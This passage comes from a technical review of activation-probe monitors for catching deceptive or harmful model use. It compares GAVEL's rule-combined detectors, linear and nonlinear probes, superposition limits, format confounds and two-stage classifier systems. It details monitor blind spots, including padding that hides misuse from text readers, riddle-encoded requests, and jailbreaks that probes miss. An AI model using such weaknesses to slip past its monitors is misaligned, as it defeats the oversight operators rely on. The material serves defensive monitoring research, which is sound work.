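Ying and colleagues offer some independent support. They found that training on all the kinds of untruth together, including sycophancy, produced a direction that worked across them. It did so even though the later training that turns a model into an assistant moves its representation of sycophancy away from its representations of other kinds of untruth. After that training, probes trained on factual truth fail on sycophancy, and vice versa. However, Natarajan and colleagues gained much less from one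 universal deception probe than from matching probes to each type of deception.

A general "harmful" axis may also merge the two conditions that a monitor has to tell apart if it should flag only harmful intent combined with deception. Mahadik and Skapars did not test this, so the argument is an inference from how they built the axis. Component analysis can separate two properties only if they vary separately in the data, but their roles include no harmless deceivers, such as the poker player, and no harmful characters who are open about a malicious purpose, such as the user asking for hospital malware.

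An axis built only from fraudsters and ordinary helpers would have the same weakness as a probe trained without partial cases. In the flat code of the worked example, the hospital and poker cases fall exactly on its boundary, so the monitor flags half of them.

Moving the threshold halfway toward the fraud case cuts this to 7.9% and misses 7.9% of frauds, which matches a probe trained on all four cases. A merged axis can therefore detect the conjunction if the operator has partial cases for setting the threshold and the axis weights the two conditions about equally. If it weights harm twice as much as deception, the best threshold between fraud and hospital misses 18.6% of frauds and flags 18.6% of hospital cases, and moving it reduces one error only by increasing the other.

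Keeping more than one component is safer. In a flat code, two directions are enough to read the conjunction, and a probe with so few weights should need few examples of each case. But the components have to cover harm as well as deception. The three highest-rated components that recurred in Yoo and Skapars' greedy lists describe denial, innocuous explanations and defensive wording, which are all ways of evading a question, so a bluff at cards might score as high on them as a fraud. A persona method for the combined condition would need roles for all four combinations of deception and harm, such as a swindler (both), a card player (deception only), an open saboteur (harm only) and an honest clerk (neither).

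### What a small subspace can lose

Component analysis ranks directions by variance, and an interaction usually contributes less variance than the conditions do. In the worked example with *c* = 0.5, harm and deception each contribute a variance of 1 and the interaction contributes 0.25. If researchers compute components from all four cases and keep the top two, they discard the interaction.

That leaves the flat code, in which single conditions transfer better, but the conjunction is harder to read and XOR is unreadable. This loss of readability is inferred from the model's assumptions, not measured in a language model.

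The nearest measurement comes from Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They had Gemma 2 2B answer trivia questions, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer, and trained a probe to tell whether the added word was right. Neither the answer's correctness nor the added word predicts the label alone, so this is the complement of XOR. They then restricted the probe to the largest components of the training data, using a close relative of principal component analysis:

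| Components kept | AUROC, TriviaQA (same source as training) | AUROC, HaluEval | AUROC, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,304 | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| 256 | 0.744 | 0.736 | 0.656 |
| 64 | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.585 |
| 16 | 0.688 | 0.683 | Not clearly above chance |

Cutting the space to 256 components made little difference to transfer. Below that, performance held up reasonably well on TriviaQA and HaluEval but collapsed on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. An operator who checked only held-out TriviaQA questions would have missed most of the drop. Using fewer directions did not improve transfer here, although it had for Jafar and colleagues. This may be because Bhandari and colleagues trained on 643,000 examples, and having that much data makes it less necessary to constrain the probe.

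Bhandari and colleagues used a nonlinear probe, which can compute XOR from separate directions for correctness and for the added word. The small subspaces' decline on PopQA could therefore come from losing part of the correctness signal rather than the interaction direction. The researchers also kept the largest components, which worked badly for Yoo and Skapars on both of their hard test sets, so a better choice of 64 directions might have preserved more.

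## The case for detecting each part separately and combining the results

An operator could train one detector for each of the ten kinds of harm and 16 kinds of deception, 26 in all, instead of a probe for each of the 160 pairings. A rule combining two detectors, such as "impersonation AND financial harm", can cover a pairing even if nobody has collected examples of that pairing. By the earlier rough estimate, reaching the halfway point would take 286 examples instead of 1,760.

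This saving depends on each detector working equally well whether or not the other part is present. It also depends on how the operator combines the scores, because some rules let a high score for one part make up for a low score for the other.

### How GAVEL builds its parts

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built on this principle. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where defenders write and share short detection rules. GAVEL's basic unit is the "cognitive element", a small piece of model behaviour that a person can name. Its 23 elements are seven directives to the user (such as to click a link), three tasks (such as creating content), six behaviours (such as making a threat) and seven topics (such as taxation).

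Rozenfeld and colleagues built training data for each element separately. They had a language model write short examples, such as threatening sentences, then asked the monitored model to think about making threats while revising each sentence. They recorded its activations as it wrote the revision. Detectors trained on these activations were more accurate than detectors trained on activations recorded while the model processed the original sentence. The researchers used 300 examples per element and collected none for particular combinations, because covering every combination would have been impractical.

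The detector is a small recurrent network, not a linear probe. It takes five tokens at a time and gives a separate probability for each element. The probabilities don't have to sum to 1, so several elements can be active on the same token. Rozenfeld and colleagues note that other classifiers would fit the same framework, but their results don't show how well linear probes would do in this role.

An element counts as present if its probability passes a threshold on any token within a window. In most of the experiments, the window is the whole conversation. Rules then combine the elements with AND, OR and NOT. When a rule is satisfied, the system can stop the model, replace its reply or steer its activations.

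The rule for phishing, for example, is

Create Content AND (Click/Enter OR Provide/Give OR Personal Information)

Suppose a user asks for a text message that claims to be from a bank and tells customers to follow a link and confirm their date of birth. Create Content activates as the model composes the message and Click/Enter activates at the instruction to follow the link, which satisfies the rule. The date of birth should also activate Personal Information, but the rule needs only one of the three elements in the bracket. If the user had asked how phishing works, the explanation might mention personal information, but Create Content should stay inactive because the model is not composing a message.

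The rule has no element for deception, so a parcel company's genuine message asking customers to click a link and choose a delivery time also satisfies it. Rules for the combined condition would need one, and the closest elements on GAVEL's list are masquerading as a human and building false credibility.

Rules can share elements. Create Content appears in four of the nine rules that Rozenfeld and colleagues tested, and Threaten appears in three. An operator can write another rule from the existing elements without retraining the detector, but adding a new element requires new training data.

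### Detection and false alarms

For each of nine kinds of misuse, Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write misuse conversations and 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. These are the average results with Mistral-7B as the monitored model:

| Method | How it works | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | Rules over elements | 0.99 | 0.96 | Below 1% |
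| Activation classifier | One class for each kind of misuse | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Text moderation | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3% |
| RepBending | Model altered to refuse | 0.87 | 0.87 | 2% |
| OpenAI Moderator | Text moderation | 0.69 | 0.69 | Below 1% |
| CircuitBreakers | Model altered to refuse | 0.68 | 0.69 | 6% |
| CAST | Direction in activation space | 0.68 | 0.59 | 60% |
| Perspective | Text toxicity score | 0.53 | 0.55 | 2% |
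| JBShield | Directions in activation space | 0.41 | 0.63 | 1% |

The activation classifier is the most informative comparison because it learns each kind of misuse as a whole. It caught about 91% of misuse conversations and GAVEL caught about 94%, so GAVEL's advantage is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms. More than half of that advantage comes from phishing, where the classifier flagged 35% of the harmless conversations and GAVEL flagged almost none.

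However, this comparison puts the classifier at an unnecessary disadvantage. Rozenfeld and colleagues trained it on 9,000 malicious dialogues and list no harmless ones in its training data, so it had no partial cases to learn from. Training it on harmless near misses as well might have closed much of the gap.

The ranking reversed on ordinary conversations, where the classifier raised fewer false alarms than GAVEL. On UltraChat, a collection of general chats with an assistant, GAVEL's false alarm rate was 8.8% and the classifier's was 3%. On everyday dialogues from another collection, the rates were 0.8% and about zero. GAVEL's false alarm rate on related harmless conversations also varies between experiments. For online shopping scams, it is close to zero in the main comparison, 4% in a comparison with GPT-4, and 14% in a test of which activations to use.

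The tested rules also relied on some examples of the combinations. Rozenfeld and colleagues set the thresholds using 50 held-out misuse conversations of each kind and 20 checked dialogues per element. This is much less data than a new classifier would need, but an operator with no examples might choose worse thresholds.

GAVEL's clearest advantage over reading the text came when someone tried to hide misuse. GPT-4 did about as well as GAVEL on plain conversations. But when the researchers mixed in large amounts of unrelated, harmless text, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for conversations that reinforce delusions and 15% for election propaganda, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in every category. In another test, a model worked self-promotion into medical advice. GPT-4 caught 24% of these conversations. GAVEL caught 73% with a rule that combined building trust with the topic of healthcare,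 though honest reassurance from a medical assistant could also satisfy that rule.

### Parts that occur at different moments

GAVEL was trained on examples that each isolate one element, but 54% of the malicious dialogues it detected had at least one token with several active elements. (An appendix gives the same percentage for all the dialogues in the evaluation.) The detector can therefore report several elements at once, though those reports may be wrong, and the elements on the shared token may not be the ones in the rule.

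Each of the nine rules needs at least two elements, so in the other 46% of dialogues the rule must have combined elements from different tokens. Operators often want this, because a romance scammer may spend an hour building trust before asking for money, and the two may never appear in the same token.

But a rule over a whole conversation can also combine unrelated parts. If a user openly asks for hospital malware and later plays poker with the model, which involves bluffing, a rule that looks for both harmful intent and deception flags the conversation, even though the two never occur together in a single activation.

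Chance errors are also more likely in long windows. If a detector wrongly reports an element on one token in 10,000, and errors on different tokens are independent, it will make at least one error in 18% of innocent conversations of 2,000 tokens. Two such detectors, each for a different element, would both make an error in 3.3% of them. A shorter window reduces these errors but misses combinations that develop slowly.

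One compromise is to choose the span separately for each concept. *ActivationReasoning* (2025) applies rules to features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Its rules can combine evidence from particular tokens, such as a mention of a bridge, with evidence from the whole text, such as sarcasm. One rule can also derive "Golden Gate Bridge" from "Bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA", and another rule can then use that result as a condition.

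Sometimes the parts must be related in a particular way, and no choice of window can check that. For example, a monitor can detect a privacy rule in the prompt and bad conduct in the reply without determining whether the conduct breaks that rule. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested whether detectors could tell if a scenario broke a stated rule, using data that crossed rules with scenarios. Every low-compute detector scored at or barely above chance. A probe trained on the crossed data reached an AUROC of at most 0.670, and it got all four judgements in a linked group right only 11.0% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. A language model that reasoned step by step reached 0.849 and got 74.4% of groups right, in a sample of 40 groups.

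### When a condition needs a product

Some conditions depend on whether two parts match, which a weighted sum of their scores cannot detect. Lee and Kondor (2026) studied this with grammar in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. In English, a subject and its verb must both be singular or both be plural. Let *s* be +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and let *v* encode the verb in the same way. The product *sv* is +1 when the subject and verb agree and −1 when they don't.

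Agreement is therefore the complement of XOR, so the square identity from the worked example shows that no weighted sum can separate matching pairs from mismatched ones. A weighted sum can still beat chance. For example, one that accepts singular pairs and rejects everything else gets three of the four combinations right. AND needs no product because each part always counts in favour of the alarm.

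Lee and Kondor trained linear probes for five grammatical concepts on Pythia-410m, a small open language model. The concepts were part of speech, number (singular or plural), tense, punctuation, and a word's role in the sentence. They then compared six ways of detecting agreement:

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule on thresholded probe scores | 0.805 |
| Weighted sum of probe scores | 0.705 |
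| Weighted sum of the number scores and their products | 0.863 |
| Weighted sum of both words' full activations | 0.695 |
| The same, with products of matching activation values | 0.730 |
| Quadratic function of the roughly 29 directions that the probes use | 0.746 |

The best method uses nine values: three scores for the subject's grammatical number, three for the verb's, and their three products. The version with products of activation values uses 3,072 values and does worse, so it helps to extract the relevant parts before combining them. But the researchers also told the best method which concept mattered, an advantage the weighted sum of probe scores lacks. The fixed rule beats both weighted sums because it uses thresholds, which are nonlinear. Once the thresholds have classified each word as singular or plural, a Boolean rule can check whether the labels match.

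Further tests show how the benefit of a product depends on the condition. For these, Lee and Kondor expanded the five concepts into 30 yes-or-no probes. The AUROCs for Pythia-410m were:

| Condition | Weighted sum | Weighted sum plus one product | All pairwise products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb agree | 0.755 | 0.955 | 0.872 |
| They agree AND the verb is in the past tense | 0.941 | 0.988 | 0.960 |
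| They agree XOR the verb is in the past tense | 0.614 | 0.803 | 0.672 |
| A word is a noun AND singular AND a subject | 0.973 | 0.984 | 0.987 |

The method in the middle column learns two weighted sums, multiplies them, and adds a third. For agreement, this beats the larger method that uses all the pairwise products, because the larger method overfits. The larger method's AUROC was 1.000 on its training data but only 0.872 on new pairs.

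The last row is an ordinary conjunction within one word. A weighted sum detects it well, and adding products helps little. An even simpler test used sentences such as "A is true. B is false." At every layer tested in two Pythia models, a weighted sum of the probe scores was enough to detect "A and B", but detecting "exactly one of A and B" required a product.

Lee and Kondor also tried to detect when a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, a safety condition that is the XOR of risk and refusal. Separate probes detected risk in the prompt with an AUROC of 0.999 and refusal in the reply with an AUROC of 0.992. A weighted sum of the two scores reached 0.906 on the combined condition, and adding the product of the two scores raised this to 0.976.

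This setup suggests that separate detectors have a practical advantage in monitoring for harmful intent combined with deception. One detector can run on the user's message, where the intent appears, and another on the reply, where the deception appears, whereas a single probe on the reply has to detect the user's intent from traces there.

### Four ways to combine two scores

Suppose two detectors give calibrated probabilities, meaning that harmful intent is really present in 80% of the cases that score 0.8. The operator could raise an alarm when both probabilities pass 0.5, or compute one score from the two and set a threshold on that. The probabilities here are invented for illustration:

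| Case | Harm | Deception | Both above 0.5? | Minimum | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear fraud | 0.90 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Veiled fraud | 0.55 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Fraud with a convincing lie | 0.95 | 0.45 | No | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Hospital malware | 0.99 | 0.20 | No | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Poker bluff | 0.10 | 0.95 | No | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
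| Tax form | 0.05 | 0.05 | No | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The average, which is a weighted sum with equal weights, ranks the hospital case above the veiled fraud. No other weights put all three frauds above all the other cases. In the worked example, a weighted sum could detect AND because each part added a fixed amount, plus noise. Here the strength of the evidence varies, and near-certainty about harm makes up for a lack of evidence of deception.

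The two thresholds reject the hospital and poker cases, but they also miss the convincing lie, which scores just below the deception threshold. With either the minimum or the product, one threshold can catch all three frauds and nothing else. Of the two harder frauds, the minimum ranks the veiled fraud higher because it depends only on the lower score, while the product ranks the convincing lie higher because it also counts that case's strong evidence of harm.

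The product is the true probability that both conditions hold if they are independent given what the detectors measured. Otherwise, the true probability can lie anywhere between *p* + *q* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *p* and *q*. This range is 0.10 to 0.55 for the veiled fraud but only 0.40 to 0.45 for the convincing lie. Taking the minimum of *p* and *q* therefore gives the highest possible estimate of the probability that both conditions hold.

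GAVEL's optional continuous score is the geometric mean of the required elements' probabilities, which for two elements is the square root of the product. It ranks cases within one rule in the same order as the product and makes scores from rules of different lengths easier to compare. However, a missing element lowers this score less sharply than it lowers the product. The hospital case scores 0.44, so the threshold must still be chosen carefully.

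### How errors combine

Suppose each detector catches 90% of the cases that contain its part and wrongly reports the part in 5% of the cases that don't. If their errors are independent, an AND rule catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of frauds made up of two parts, 73% with three parts and 59% with five. For the rule to catch 90% of two-part combinations, each detector has to catch about 95% of the cases that contain its part.

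The detectors' false alarm rates on innocent conversations also multiply, so both make a mistake on the same tax question only 0.25% of the time. In the hospital case, harm really is present, so only the deception detector has to make a mistake, and the rule raises a false alarm 4.5% of the time. Joining detectors with AND therefore gives a much lower false alarm rate on ordinary traffic than on partial cases.

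These figures change if the detectors' errors are correlated, as they might be if both respond to formal banking language. If their errors on innocent conversations have a correlation of 0.3, the false alarm rate rises from 0.25% to 1.7%. If they always err on the same conversations, it reaches 5%, and the second detector does nothing to reduce false alarms. Correlated misses help slightly. With a correlation of 0.3, the share of frauds caught rises from 81% to 84%, because more of the misses fall on the same frauds.

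An operator therefore can't work out a rule's false alarm rate from the false alarm rates of its individual detectors. It has to run the whole rule on innocent conversations and count the alarms.

### If one part changes how the other looks

The main objection to combining detectors is that the direction for one part may shift when the other part is present. For example, a deception detector trained on harmless bluffs may miss deception in a fraud. Superposition is one reason to expect such shifts, which are smaller when a part's directions in different settings are closer to parallel.

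The model from the worked example shows what is at stake. Train a linear probe for harm only on cases without deception, and one for deception only on cases without harm, then join them with AND. Compare this with a single linear probe for the conjunction, trained on all four cases:

| | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two probes: frauds missed | 4.5% | 17% | 67% |
| Two probes: hospital cases flagged | 2.2% | 9% | 50% |
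| Single probe: frauds missed | 7.9% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| Single probe: hospital cases flagged | 7.9% | 4.2% | 1.0% |

In the flat code (*c* = 0), the two probes do better than the single probe, even though their training data contained no frauds. Their combined boundary has a corner, which fits a conjunction better than a straight line does. But with a moderate interaction, the single probe does better, because each of the two probes relies partly on a signal that changes sign when the other part is present.

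GAVEL's results are some evidence against a large shift, since its detector learned elements in isolation and its rules still worked on full conversations. The evidence is indirect because an element has to pass its threshold on only one token, so the detector could miss it wherever it overlaps with another element and still find it elsewhere in the conversation. Rozenfeld and colleagues could test the objection directly by comparing how often the detector finds a known element on tokens with and without a second element.

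Lee and Kondor's agreement test cannot show whether one part changes the other's activation, because they took each subject and its paired verb from different sentences. They did this to keep the methods from recognizing sentences. Their tests of conjunctions within a single word are more relevant, and in those tests the parts combined well. But they trained the probes for those parts on ordinary text, in which nouns are sometimes singular and sometimes plural, rather than on data that isolated one feature at a time.

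*When Rule Violations Are Rare* (2026) replaces the fixed AND with a small network that learns to combine the parts. If the training data contain no examples of a combination, the method builds them from parts of different samples and labels them using the known rule. For the combined condition, it could pair the harm from a malware request with the deception from a poker game and label the result positive. The network can learn how the parts' scores depend on each other, but each part of an artificial example is unchanged from its original setting, so the example won't reflect any difference in how deception looks in a real fraud.

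A more direct remedy is to train each detector on examples with and without the other part, which requires collecting some examples of the combination. In the worked example, this makes each probe's error rate 2.3% at every value of *c*, so the joined rule misses 4.5% of frauds however strong the interaction is. With 26 detectors, an operator could train on a sample of the 160 pairings and hold out others to test whether the detectors still work on new combinations.

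## The case that a linear score is not enough

Most of the monitors described so far depend on weighted sums of activations, and some researchers doubt that such a sum should make the final decision. One reason is that a model can store more concepts than its activations have dimensions, and a weighted sum may then be too simple to pick one of them out. The other is that a probe can score perfectly on its test data by detecting something that merely accompanies the condition, such as the layout of the prompt.

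### Linear storage and linear recovery

In the worked example, harmful intent and deception had perpendicular directions. A model with more concepts than dimensions can't make all of their directions perpendicular, so some must overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, which people often treat as the same thing. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by its concept's strength. Linear accessibility means that linear probes can recover those strengths. Under superposition, concepts can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible.

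Suppose concept *i* has strength *z*ᵢ and direction **a**ᵢ. A probe for concept 1 with direction **b** then gives

score = *z*₁(**b** · **a**₁) + *z*₂(**b** · **a**₂) + *z*₃(**b** · **a**₃) + …

The first term is the signal, and the others are interference from other active concepts. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many dimensions keep this interference small. If at most *k* of *m* concepts are active, each with a strength of at most 1, the total interference stays below a tolerance *ε* when every overlap is below *ε*/*k*. Random directions achieve this when the number of dimensions is proportional to *k*² log *m* / *ε*².

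No arrangement can do much better. Garg and colleagues proved that linear recovery needs at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) · log(*m*/*k*) dimensions, even if each probe only has to detect whether its concept is present. Nonlinear methods need only on the order of *k* · log(*m*/*k*). These methods come from compressed sensing, which reconstructs signals from few measurements by assuming that most of the signal is zero.

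Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million concepts with 100 active at once. The formulas give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery. Many language models have activations of about 4,096 numbers, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear recovery. Both figures leave out constant factors, so they only indicate scale. In the team's simulations, nonlinear recovery needed about twice as many dimensions as the formula gives.

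The linear bound is also a worst case, because it requires probes for all million concepts to be right on every possible combination, while an operator needs only one or two probes that are right on most inputs. Suppose 100 concepts are active at strength 1, in random directions in 4,096 dimensions. When a probe reads one of them, the other 99 add interference with a standard deviation of about √(99/4,096), or 0.16, to a signal of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe is wrong on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs. A probe that adds two such directions to detect a conjunction, with a threshold of 1.5, misses about 1.1% of inputs with both concepts and wrongly flags about 1.1% of inputs with only one.

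Linear probes can work well on average even when they cannot classify every combination of concepts correctly. They make errors on inputs whose active concepts happen to push the score in the same direction, and a new subject area or an attacker could produce many such inputs.

Nonlinear recovery can also fail to detect conjunctions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how two concepts can be stored in a single dimension, one in the positive direction and the other in the negative. A readout that ignores negative values recovers the first concept, and one that ignores positive values recovers the second. When both concepts are rare, these readouts capture almost all the variation in each, while the best linear readout captures half. But if both are present at full strength, they cancel out and the activation is zero, just as it is when neither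 is present, so no readout of that dimension could detect the conjunction.

### Holding out a pair of concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested recovery on pairs of concepts that had not occurred together in training. In their simplest example, three concepts share two dimensions. The training data pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data pair concept 1 with concept 3.

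For a safety monitor, the concepts might be deception, role-play and harmful intent. The developers have training examples of role-played deception and role-played harm, and they want a deception probe that also works on deception with harmful intent outside role-play. In the training data, deception always comes with role-play, so the probe can use signs of role-play as a shortcut. Because the concept directions overlap, a flat boundary that fits the training pairs may also misclassify examples of the new pair. In the three-concept example, linear probes for two of the concepts fitted the training pairs well but failed on the new pair. The probe for the third concept was inaccurate even on the training pairs.

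The larger simulations used 50 to 10,000 concepts and compared linear probes with two methods that decompose an activation before classifying it. Both methods use a dictionary, which is a list of candidate concept directions.

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions together with an encoder, a small network that estimates in one pass which directions are active. Both are trained to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time. Per-input sparse inference replaces the encoder with a search, run separately for each activation, for a small set of dictionary directions that add up to it. The search revises all the strengths together over a hundred or more steps. Both methods then apply a linear classifier to the recovered strengths, so the final step is still a weighted sum.

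Per-input inference with the true dictionary classified about 97% of the held-out combinations correctly at every scale. With a dictionary learned from the data, it classified 92% correctly for up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations, but it was less accurate than the probe at larger scales. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe at any scale.

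The main obstacle was learning the dictionary. Keeping a sparse autoencoder's dictionary but replacing its encoder with the per-input search brought little improvement. With 5,000 concepts, neither method learned directions close to the true ones. The simulations show that better recovery is possible in principle, but an operator has no true dictionary for a language model and no proven way to learn one at that scale.

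The linear probe also looks better when measured by AUROC, which stayed near 0.93 on held-out combinations as the number of concepts grew, even though the probe's estimates of the individual concepts became almost unrelated to the true values. The accuracy and AUROC figures come from slightly different readouts, but they suggest that part of the probe's failure is a misplaced threshold, which an operator could correct with a few examples of the new combination.

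### Results on real models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the three methods on eight text classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession from a biography or the topic of a news story. They used activations from Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and Gemma 2 2B. The average accuracies were:

| What the final classifier reads | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 92.21% | 95.62% |
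| Sparse autoencoder features | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Strengths from per-input sparse inference | 92.38% | 95.79% |

Per-input inference beat the ordinary probe on six of the eight tasks with Gemma, but the average gain was less than 0.2 percentage points on either model. These tests show that the method can run on real activations without losing accuracy. Because they held out no combinations of concepts, they leave open whether linear probes on language models fail on new pairs as they did in the simulations. The team notes that no public benchmark for natural text withholds known combinations.

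### Perfect accuracy from the format

A probe can also fail when there is no geometric obstacle, because its training data let it learn an easier distinction. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish three kinds of reasoning. They took 250 problems for each kind, using a different benchmark for each: logic puzzles for deduction, school science questions for induction, and questions about the best explanation of two observations for abduction. At layer 32 of 40, the probe was 100% accurate, and the three groups formed clearly separate clusters.

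Each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so a probe that recognised the benchmark would do equally well. Sahoo and colleagues trained a probe to name the benchmark, and it was also 100% accurate. The explanation problems had two answer options while the others had four, but this was not the only cue, because the probe still separated the two remaining kinds almost perfectly when the researchers kept only the four-option problems.

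Sahoo and colleagues then removed from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the benchmark's identity, the number of options and the length of the reply. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%. The paper's title attributes the probe's success to format, but this control cannot establish that. Benchmark and reasoning type are the same label in this dataset, so removing information about one also removes information about the other. The probe would therefore fall to chance even if the model did represent each kind of reasoning differently. They acknowledge that the control may remove genuine signal, and suggest removing only the option count and reply length as a next step.

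Two further tests are consistent with their interpretation but do not prove it. When they sorted the model's written reasoning by its similarity to descriptions of the three kinds, it matched the intended kind only 42.5% of the time. Pushing activations along the direction between two kinds changed the results no more reliably than pushing them in random directions, although this test used at most 15 problems. The safest conclusion is that the 100% figure is not evidence about reasoning, because reasoning cannot be separated from its source in this dataset.

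Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a design that can separate them. The question was whether a probe on Llama 3.1 8B can tell if a prompt is a test or an ordinary user request. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and chat messages, which also differ in layout. Devbunova added the two missing groups, consisting of chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions and conversational test items. The table shows the share of each group that the probe classified as a test:

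| Prompts | Trained on benchmark questions and chat messages | Trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0% | 100% |
| Chat messages | 0% | 0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned the layout and was wrong almost every time layout and purpose disagreed. Rewriting chat messages in a formal academic tone, without changing the layout, had almost no effect. Training the same kind of linear probe on all four groups fixed most of the errors, so the problem was the training data. The retrained probe's scores may still be too high, because its training and test prompts came from the same four collections and it could have learned to recognise each collection.

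### When harmful and deceptive examples share a style

A dataset for the combined condition can easily have the same flaw. Suppose developers ask a language model to write 1,000 scam messages as positive examples and take the negatives from ordinary chats. The scams may share a polite, urgent tone, a typical length and stock phrases. A probe could then reach an AUROC near 1 by detecting model-written business prose. It would flag a real bank's security notice and miss a scam written in slang.

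Partial cases don't solve this if each case has its own format. If the frauds are emails, the malware requests are code, the bluffs are game transcripts and the innocent examples are questions, the probe can again identify the format. Developers could adapt Devbunova's design by writing all four cases in every format. With emails and chats, this gives eight groups, including harmless deceptive emails and openly harmful ones. Developers can also keep one format out of training and test the probe on it.

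Another check is to compare the probe with a classifier trained on the words alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) does this for harmful requests. The training set pairs dangerous questions with safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" On this set, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the text classifier's. On prompts from other sources, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm.

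A probe that correctly detects harmful requests may still fail to predict the model's reply. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) treats these as separate targets and argues that success at detecting harmful requests does not validate a claim about the model's behaviour.

### A probe as the first stage

Developers can limit the damage from a probe's mistakes by using it to select suspicious cases for a stronger classifier. Google and Anthropic have tested such systems, though for single areas of misuse and not for harmful intent combined with deception.

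In the two-stage system from Kramár and colleagues, the probe clears requests that score below one threshold and flags those that score above a higher one, so only the uncertain requests in between reach the language model. Their selected probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap.

Their comparison of individual classifiers shows what a simple linear probe can miss. The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and the long inputs run to hundreds of thousands of tokens:

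| Classifier | Overall error | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 6.18% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 8.63% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% |
| Selected attention probe | 2.64% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 2.04% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% |

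Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The probes in the first two rows both score each token linearly and differ only in how they combine the scores. The attention probe avoids most of the first probe's missed attacks and most of the second's false alarms. It passes each token's activation through a small nonlinear network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and takes the highest average. The overall figures therefore support a more complex readout, but part of the plain probe's failure comes from how it combines tokens.

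*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes its reply. When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

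The classifier reads the reply together with the request because either can look harmless alone. In one example, a user poses a riddle in which "winter's breath" stands for hydrochloric acid, and the model explains how to capture it. A classifier given only the reply may not flag it.

Training the probe raises a similar difficulty, because the label applies to a whole exchange and a harmful exchange often starts harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and give most weight in training to the passages it scores as most harmful. The probe then receives little penalty for scoring a harmless opening as harmless.

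The system ran in the background on real traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier one that ran a language model on every exchange. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to break the new system, compared with two in 226,000 attempts on the earlier system. These counts are too small to show that the new system is more robust, but there is no sign in them that using less computation made it weaker.

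A two-stage system makes the probe's task easier for the combined condition. The probe can pass along the hospital malware request and the poker bluff as well as the fraud, provided the second classifier can distinguish the fraud from the other two. But a fraud that the probe scores as harmless never reaches the second classifier, so the system misses any fraud that either stage misses, as an AND rule over two detectors would.

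High probe scores can also cause false positives. In a system with an upper threshold, a probe that relies mostly on harm could flag the hospital request without sending it to the second classifier. In a weighted sum like Anthropic's, a very high probe score can outweigh a low classifier score. An operator who wants to flag only requests that meet every condition could avoid both problems by letting the second classifier alone decide every case it receives.

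### The reply from defenders of linear probes

Linear probes remain attractive partly because they need so little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. An operator can therefore run the probe on all traffic.

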